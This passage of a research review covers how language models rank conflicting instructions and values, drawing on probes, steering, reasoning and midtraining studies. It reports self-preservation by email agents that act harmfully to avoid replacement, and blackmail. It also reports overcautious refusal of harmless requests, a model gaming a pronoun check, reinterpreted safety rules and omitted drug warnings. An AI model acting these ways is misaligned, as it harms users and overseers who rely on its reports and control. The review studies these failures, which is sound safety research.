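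The benchmark also has 299 prompts in which the system message sets a restriction and the user asks for something compatible with it. Models handled 96.6% of these correctly on average, which is evidence against the rule "obey the system message and ignore the user". These prompts are the closest available test of whether released models still follow a lower-ranked instruction when it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one.

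Few of the responses that resisted instructions in tool text were refusals. In a sample of 10,000 such responses, a judge model rated 79% as fully completing the user's task and another 17% as substantially completing it. McCauley and colleagues did not run this check on conflicts with the system message, where a model can obey a ban by refusing the task.

In professional work, how well models follow a rule also depends on its subject. *TenetBench* (2026), a set of Russian-language tasks published in October, tests whether models respect professional codes of ethics when a request conflicts with them. Models completed 43.5% of requests involving confidentiality without breaching the code, but only 9.6% of the others. They refused both kinds about equally often. They did worst on procedural duties and conflicts of interest. The proposed explanation is that confidentiality resembles privacy,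 which general safety training already covers.

### Preferences that override the role labels

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, measured such preferences directly, although in GPT-4o-generation models that are now far out of date. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible requirements, such as English versus French, or at least 300 words versus fewer than 50. They put each requirement in the system message in turn, with its opposite in the user message.

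The six models followed a single requirement 75% to 91% of the time. In a conflict, they followed only the system message's requirement between 9.6% and 45.8% of the time, on average. To find out why, Geng and colleagues calculated two measures:

priority adherence = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

constraint bias = (R_x − R_y) / (R_x + R_y)

R₁ is the share of responses that satisfy only the higher-priority requirement, and R₂ is the share that satisfy only the lower-priority one. R_x and R_y are the shares that satisfy each of two opposing requirements, x and y, when both appear in the user's message and neither has priority. A bias of 0 means no preference, and a bias of 1 or −1 means that the model always chooses the same requirement.

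Many biases were above 0.5 in size. All six models preferred lower case to capitals, more sentences to fewer, and leaving out certain keywords to including them. Other preferences varied between models, with Qwen-7B strongly favouring short answers and Llama-8B long ones. Separate preferences of different strengths fit a weighted balance better than an overriding rule.

The researchers also put both requirements in one user message and attributed them to people or sources of different standing. The table gives priority adherence for each cue:

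| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* article over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Every social cue produced a higher figure than the role labels did. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn social hierarchies from ordinary text before any training on roles. This supports the objection that "respect authority" may already be a simple rule for a pretrained model.

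However, the columns are hard to compare because their baselines differ. In the first column, the system message always came before the user message, and the user message contained the task, so a model that always followed the latest instruction would score 0%. In the other columns, the researchers varied the order and who made which request, so a model that ignored the cue would score about 50%. Compared with that 50% baseline, consensus swayed all three models and every cue swayed GPT-4o mini, but the CEO's authority barely affected Qwen-7B, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern more often than the CEO. Qwen-7B's 14.4% in the first column means that it sided with the user in about 86% of its clear choices, so that score doesn't reflect confusion either.

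Identifying the conflict seemed to help some models. GPT-4o mentioned the contradiction in 12% of its responses, and only 0.7% of those followed just the lower-priority requirement, but about half satisfied neither requirement.

### Rankings of values

Developers also want models to balance broad values such as honesty, harmlessness and respect for a user's choices. Researchers usually have no correct answer for these trade-offs, so they look for a ranking in the model's choices.

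Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, built ConflictScope, a program that writes scenarios in which two values from a given list conflict. They found that models favoured protective values such as harmlessness more in multiple-choice questions, and personal values such as user autonomy more in open-ended conversations. The models' priorities therefore depended partly on the form of the question, which fits switching by context better than a fixed ranking. Adding a detailed ranking of values to the system message improved agreement with that ranking by 14%.

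Multiple-choice questions may distort the results. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), it is hard to see which value a model puts first unless values conflict, but forcing a choice between two options makes the model's answers very sensitive to the wording. The study instead gives models more than two options.

A fixed set of weights predicts some models' choices well. In the Alignment Forum post *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, Tim used answers to 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other. He fitted a score to each of 3,302 values with the Bradley–Terry formula, which is also behind the three-weight model, and used the scores to predict choices left out of the fitting. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o and 62.4% for o4-mini.

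The high figures suggest that Grok-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have fairly stable priorities, but a strict ranking would also produce high figures, and none of the questions required a choice between one higher-ranked value and several lower-ranked ones. The models with low figures could be switching priorities by context, or the questions and value labels may not capture what those models respond to.

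Refusals did not follow the same weights. Tim reworded borderline harmful requests to appeal to values that each model ranked highly, but this generally didn't change whether the model refused. The post suggests that training can instil something like hard rules that overpower other values. That would resemble the milder overriding rule, "obey A and otherwise behave as before", with a weighted balance of values guiding the rest of the model's behaviour. The evidence is thin, since the test began with ten handwritten requests and mentioning a value in passing may not make it relevant to the decision.

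Tang, Liu and colleagues argue in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) that no single order can describe a model's priorities. They represent instructions and values as points in a graph, with an arrow from one to another if the model puts the first ahead in a given context. The arrows can reverse when the context changes. For example, a novelist may want creativity ahead of factual accuracy, while a researcher wants the opposite. An attacker could exploit this by claiming to be a journalist who needs a phishing email to expose a polluter, so that justice seems to outweigh safety.

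Tang and colleagues offer examples but no experiments, so they explain how switching could work but don't show how common it is. Their graph suggests a useful test, which is to count how often the arrows form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Three pairs have eight possible sets of winners, two of which are cycles, so a model that picked each winner at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. A model with a fixed ranking or fixed weights would produce cycles only by mistake.

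The strongest evidence for switching comes from *To Whom Do Language Models Align?*, a 2026 study of ten leading models in 7,136 legal and medical scenarios where the interests of users, the demands of institutions and professional standards conflict. For example, a hospital administrator might order a cheaper treatment that the evidence does not support. Models generally upheld professional standards when asked for advice, but often didn't when asked to carry out a task with the same content, such as drafting a document. Whether the user or the institution prevailed also differed between medicine and law, and the patterns varied across model families.

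These failures were mostly harmful answers that left out information the model demonstrably had, so lack of knowledge does not explain them. In one case, a model's reasoning included the fact that a drug had been withdrawn, but under pressure from an authority the model recommended the drug without mentioning this. A model with an overriding rule would have favoured the same party throughout. These results look more like the if-else compromises in Kokotajlo's forecast, with the type of task and the profession as the conditions.

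### From behaviour back to training

None of these studies can trace a model's behaviour to the conflicts in its training data, because the companies do not publish those data. GLM 5's results would be expected if its training conflicts were mostly attempts to steal information or misuse tools, but general safety training without ranked instructions could produce the same pattern. Geng and colleagues attribute the preference for lower case to the text models learn from before any instruction training, and they attribute GPT-4o's caution after detecting a conflict to OpenAI's training on ranked instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested against a model that lacked the training in question.

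Liu and colleagues built ConflictScope partly because existing alignment datasets contain few conflicts between values. If private datasets are similar, training may leave the order of many values unsettled, and the order would then depend on what the model had learned elsewhere. That could produce the switching seen in law and medicine without any overriding rule. To test this, researchers would need a developer to release a model's conflict data and versions of the model from before and after training on that data. They could then check whether the order is least stable for pairs of values missing from the data.

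## Is a principle that no longer shows in behaviour gone from the model?

A model's responses can show that it ignores an instruction, but not what has happened to that instruction inside the model. Suppose the bank's assistant has stopped repeating users' questions. The principle behind that habit, C, could be in any of three states:

- **Erased.** Nothing inside the model corresponds to the principle any more.
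- **Hidden.** The model still registers the principle, but this has no effect on its responses.
- **Dormant.** The model follows the principle only when the prompt reminds it or when it reasons at length before answering.

A reminder is enough to restore a dormant principle, and a little training may be enough for a hidden one, but a developer has to teach an erased one from the start.

The user's request is in the prompt each time, so training cannot remove its words. But training can erase the model's tendency to treat such a request as something to follow, or what the model has learned about where the request ranks. A value such as honesty usually isn't stated in the prompt, so training could in principle remove it altogether.

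Telling the states apart takes several tests. The easiest is to add a reminder or let the model reason for longer. Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads a text. They train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to detect particular information in these numbers. Because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses, researchers also change the activations, which is known as steering, and check whether the behaviour changes too. Finally, they can retrain the model on a few examples and check whether it learns the principle faster than a model that never had it.

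| State | Reminder or longer reasoning | Steering | Retraining on a few examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | No effect | No effect | As slow as learning it for the first time |
| Hidden | No effect | Restores the behaviour | Fast |
| Dormant | Restores the behaviour | Restores the behaviour | Fast |

These predictions are idealised, and each test can mislead. For example, a reminder that spells out the principle may supply it instead of reactivating something the model already had.

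Earlier research gave reason to expect that a principle could remain in a model after it stopped showing in behaviour. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues took image classifiers that relied on a shortcut, such as judging a bird by its background, and retrained only the last layer on images in which the shortcut failed. The classifiers began to use the real features, which the earlier layers must already have been computing. In 2023, Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning often hid a model's abilities without removing them, and that a little further training brought them back. Neither study involved instructions that compete for priority, but researchers have since begun to look for such instructions inside language models.

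### Predicting and changing which instruction wins

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, wrote 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, such as answering in JSON or in plain English. A script checked which of the two each response followed. They tested eight open models under four conditions:

- one requirement in the system message, and only a task from the user
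- one requirement in the user's message, and no system message
- opposing requirements in the system and user messages
- both opposing requirements in the user's message

The researchers also swapped the requirements within each pair. Every model followed a single requirement more than 94% of the time. When the requirements conflicted, the share of responses that followed the system message ranged from 10%, for Llama-3.1-8B, to 96%.

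The last condition separates authority from position, which many tests of ranked instructions fail to do. If a model simply follows whichever instruction comes first, it should do so just as often when both are in the user's message as when the first is in the system message. But moving the first instruction into the system message made Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, 45 percentage points more likely to follow it, and Llama-3.1-8B 29 points less likely. The order of the instructions therefore cannot fully explain either model's behaviour.

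A model could mention a conflict without resolving it by rank. Gemma-3-27B commented on the contradiction in 34% of its responses to conflicts, but the system role changed its choices by only 2 points, probably because its prompt format merges the system message into the user's.

Llama-3.1-8B behaved almost as if it had the overriding rule "obey the user", so the researchers looked inside it for anything that favoured the system message. They read its activations at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. Their best probe predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of this could be predicted without the activations, since a classifier that knew only the two requirements, how the prompt worded them and which message each was in reached 80%.

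The best probes for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, reached 95% and 93%, but they read tokens from the response. The Qwen probe read the last token, by which point the response already favoured one side.

The probes predict which instruction the model will follow, not which one it represents as having priority. A model with no representation of authority, but a strong tendency to answer in plain English rather than JSON, would also have activations that predict the winner. Balp-Straffon and colleagues acknowledge that any model that produces both outcomes must encode the difference somewhere. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that Llama still represents the system message's priority.

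Steering provides stronger evidence. The researchers trained a probe on each of four kinds of conflict, averaged the four resulting directions, and added the average to the activations at layer 12 while the model generated its responses. Among coherent responses, the share that followed the system message rose from 13.2% to 53.0%, so the model's preference for the user was not fixed.

But the steering did not work for every pair of instructions. When the system message asked for plain English and the user asked for JSON, the steered model obeyed the system message 85% of the time, but it almost never did when the requests were swapped. For this pair, the steering may have pushed the model towards plain English as much as towards obeying the system message. A preference for particular content cannot explain the results on list formats and opening words, where steering worked whichever request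 was in the system message.

Some answers counted as successes also didn't follow the system message. In one example, the system message required the present tense and the user asked for the past. The steered model wrote in the future tense about never being able to save money, and the script classified the answer as present tense.

The direction that best separated the two outcomes was nearly useless for steering, raising compliance only to 15.6%. The model does not necessarily act on information that a probe can easily read.

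These results fit a hidden principle better than an erased one, but they aren't conclusive. Llama can clearly follow a system message, since it does so when no other instruction conflicts with it. Steering shows that something inside the model can change which of the two instructions it follows, but not that training once gave the system message priority and another habit then hid it.

### A general sense of authority or many separate habits

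In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' tests, probes trained on one category of conflict mostly did not work on the others. Probes for Qwen2.5-7B averaged 68% on their own category and 50% on other categories, which is no better than chance. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 65% and 56%. A model with a full ranking would need some general way to represent priority, because the same order has to settle conflicts about language, tone and format, so a probe trained on one category should work on the others. The pattern looks more like separate habits, such as the preferences that Geng and colleagues measured, than one general representation of priority. Llama may have some shared component, since averaging the four directions steered it better than any one of them did.

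Models also seem to represent respect for authority in general differently from respect for the system message. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) compared conflicts between system and user messages with conflicts between people or sources of different social standing. Probes could predict the outcome from about the tenth layer, and the direction they found for system and user messages was distinct from those for the three kinds of social conflict. This weakens the argument that a pretrained model already has a simple rule for ranked instructions because its training data includes so much about managers and employees. The model may have such a rule for people but not connect it with message roles.

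Broad values appear to share more structure. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, studied conflicts among ten values in five open models. They gave each value a position on an internal axis and predicted the outcome of a conflict from the gap between the two values' positions, together with the model's activations on that conflict. Their method resembles the three-weight model, except that the prediction also depends on the particular request and response.

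The researchers worked out the positions from some pairs of values and tested them on a pair they had left out. Given one response that broke the stated priority and one that respected it, the method picked out the violation 69% to 81% of the time on average, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. When the missing pair involved helpfulness or user autonomy, the method did almost as well as a probe trained on that pair. It did worse on conflicts between two protective values, such as honesty and privacy.

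The shared axis therefore more clearly captured the contrast between serving the user and protecting someone than any order among the protective values. If that contrast is also more available during training, in Hermann and colleagues' sense, a rule like "protection first" would be easier to learn than a full ranking. Che and Wu did not test this, because they examined trained models and wrote the priorities into the prompts.

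Their method also failed when it had too few comparisons, as training on conflicts can. In one version, only a single pair of values linked privacy to honesty and fairness, and the method ranked both honesty and fairness incorrectly relative to privacy.

Steering Qwen2.5-7B along these directions changed its trade-offs as intended on all eight pairs tested. The average shift was 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 3.2 for random directions. So the shared axis influences behaviour, at least in this model.

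### Does reasoning bring lower principles back?

If a principle is dormant, a model should follow it more often after thinking about which instructions apply, as GPT-5.4 did on the test with twelve levels. Zheng and colleagues compared four conditions: answering directly, reasoning first, reasoning with a reminder, and reasoning after training on their data. The reminder tells the model to think about how the system and user messages relate, and that the system message takes precedence. These are the scores on conflicts in IHEval:

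| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and reminder | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.2% | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1% | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.1% | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 42.9% | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |

The largest model mostly retained the priority of system messages, even when its behaviour didn't show it. Reasoning and a short reminder raised its success rate on conflicts from 42.9% to 91.0%, and training added only 1.5 points. The gain from reasoning alone is better evidence that the model already had the ranking, because the reminder states the ranking and may have supplied it. The smaller models needed training to improve much further, and even then they failed on at least a third of the conflicts.

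The training used GRPO with groups of four responses. As in IH-Challenge, a script checked only the higher-priority requirement, so a model was not penalised for ignoring the rest of the user's request. The data were also imperfect. Zheng and colleagues had a language model check 500 of the rewritten prompts, and it found no conflict in 12.5% of them.

Part of what the models learned transferred to other situations. Although the training conversations had only one turn, Qwen3-8B's score on conflicts in longer conversations rose from 40.6% to 84.5%. Attempts to talk it into harmful answers succeeded 41.3% of the time, down from 64.1%, even though the training data contained no safety examples. But its score on conflicts involving tool outputs, which the training data didn't cover, rose only from 33.3% to 38.7%. The model had become much better at putting the system message above the user,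 but only slightly better at ranking tool outputs below them.

Zheng and colleagues also trained models on the same data without letting them reason, and others on uncontested prompts only. They tested each model in the way it had learned to answer, so the ones trained without reasoning also answered without it. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that a model answered when its system message contained safety rules:

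| Model and training | Uncontested prompts | Conflicts | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, conflicts and reasoning | 89.9% | 63.5% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, conflicts without reasoning | 57.0% | 45.3% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, uncontested prompts only | 88.5% | 54.0% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, conflicts and reasoning | 91.3% | 66.0% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, conflicts without reasoning | 88.4% | 62.1% | 12.8% |
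| Qwen3-14B, uncontested prompts only | 91.1% | 53.0% | 98.0% |

The 14-billion-parameter model trained without reasoning came close to following the rule "refuse whenever A is mentioned". It refused 87% of the harmless requests, even though half of its training prompts contained no conflict and none of them concerned safety. Its IHEval scores barely reflected this. Before training, the model answered 99.6% of the same requests without reasoning, but the comparison is not exact because its system message at that point contained no safety rules.

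Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, developed a different overriding rule when trained without reasoning. In one test, the prompt asked it to shorten a book description and include at least five pronouns. Its whole answer was "She", "Her", "Their", "It" and "Its". This met the pronoun requirement, which a script could check, but did not shorten the description.

Reasoning during training therefore seems to protect lower principles, but little suggests that it revives them. With the same reminder in the prompt, training on conflicts raised the Qwen models' scores on uncontested prompts by less than 4 points, and training on uncontested prompts alone did about as well. Training on conflicts mainly improved how well the models enforced the system message. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often a trained model keeps the compatible part of a user's request during a conflict, which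 would test revival more directly.

Correct reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct response either. In one failure, the system message allowed fewer than four words in capitals and required at least ten sentences, while the user asked for at least five words in capitals and at most five sentences. The trained model concluded that the system message took precedence and that it could write at most three words in capitals. It then wrote ten sentences, each beginning with a word in capitals.

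### Teaching the reasons behind principles

Developers can also try to teach a model the reasons for its principles, so that it can work out how to respond to conflicts its training data doesn't cover. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. During midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained models on invented documents that discussed the rules the models should follow and the reasons for them.

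In the simplest experiment, two copies of Llama-3.1-8B were trained on different documents and then given identical fine-tuning on cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents attributed these preferences to valuing affordability, and the second copy's attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

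Conflicts that all involve A leave the same kind of ambiguity, and the cheese experiment suggests that documents explaining the ranking could make a model more likely to learn the intended rule. However, the experiment didn't test a ranking, since neither value had to give way to the other.

Li and colleagues also tested models as company email agents that discover they may be replaced and can do something harmful to prevent it. Qwen2.5-32B took the harmful option 68% of the time before the added training, and 5% of the time after midtraining followed by fine-tuning on ordinary conversations. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, without midtraining, lowered the rate only to 48%. With Qwen3-32B, this second method matched the first once the researchers used enough fine-tuning data.

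A further experiment compared two ways of expanding a set of five rules: explaining the values behind each rule, or adding more detailed subrules. Both reduced harmful behaviour, but explanations did more to prevent models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted rules this way in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

Anthropic researchers report a similar benefit from including reasons in fine-tuning data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant refused to pursue its goal by unethical means. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour in similar test scenarios only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The examples without explanations resemble training examples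 that show which of two conflicting instructions should win but not why.

In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

Training a model on documents about its values may not lastingly improve how it resolves conflicts between them. In an experiment with a 120-billion-parameter model, researchers added documents about Anthropic's constitution during midtraining. These models blackmailed about 18 percentage points less often than a comparison model, both immediately and after two further rounds of fine-tuning. At first, they were also better at resolving conflicts between values, the improvement that matters most for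 a ranking, but they lost that advantage after the first round. Introducing the most central values first made little lasting difference. The fine-tuning was much smaller than in a commercial model, and the experiment had no comparison model that received the same content during fine-tuning instead of midtraining.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a largely negative result. The researchers trained models similar to o4-mini on 230,000 fictional documents about AI systems that behaved either well or badly, then trained them to reason about mathematics and code. The two versions still differed on questions close to the documents, but the differences mostly disappeared in realistic conversations and agent tasks. The documents were about other AI systems and did not explain the model's own principles, and the later training included nothing on safety. Either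 of these differences from Kutasov and colleagues' experiments could explain why the effect lasted there but faded here.

*Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its traits and then on conversations that demonstrated them. The conversations were effective at making the traits hold up in unfamiliar situations, so documents may not be the essential part of the training.

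OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec reflects the same ambition. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions run out. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the reorganisation around five values is meant to explain why the model should act as the document describes. These statements describe OpenAI's intent and are not evidence that training on the new text teaches a fuller ranking.

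The choice of examples will matter if OpenAI trains on them. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new ones fail to teach the model what to do in difficult cases, because several principles favour the same response in each.
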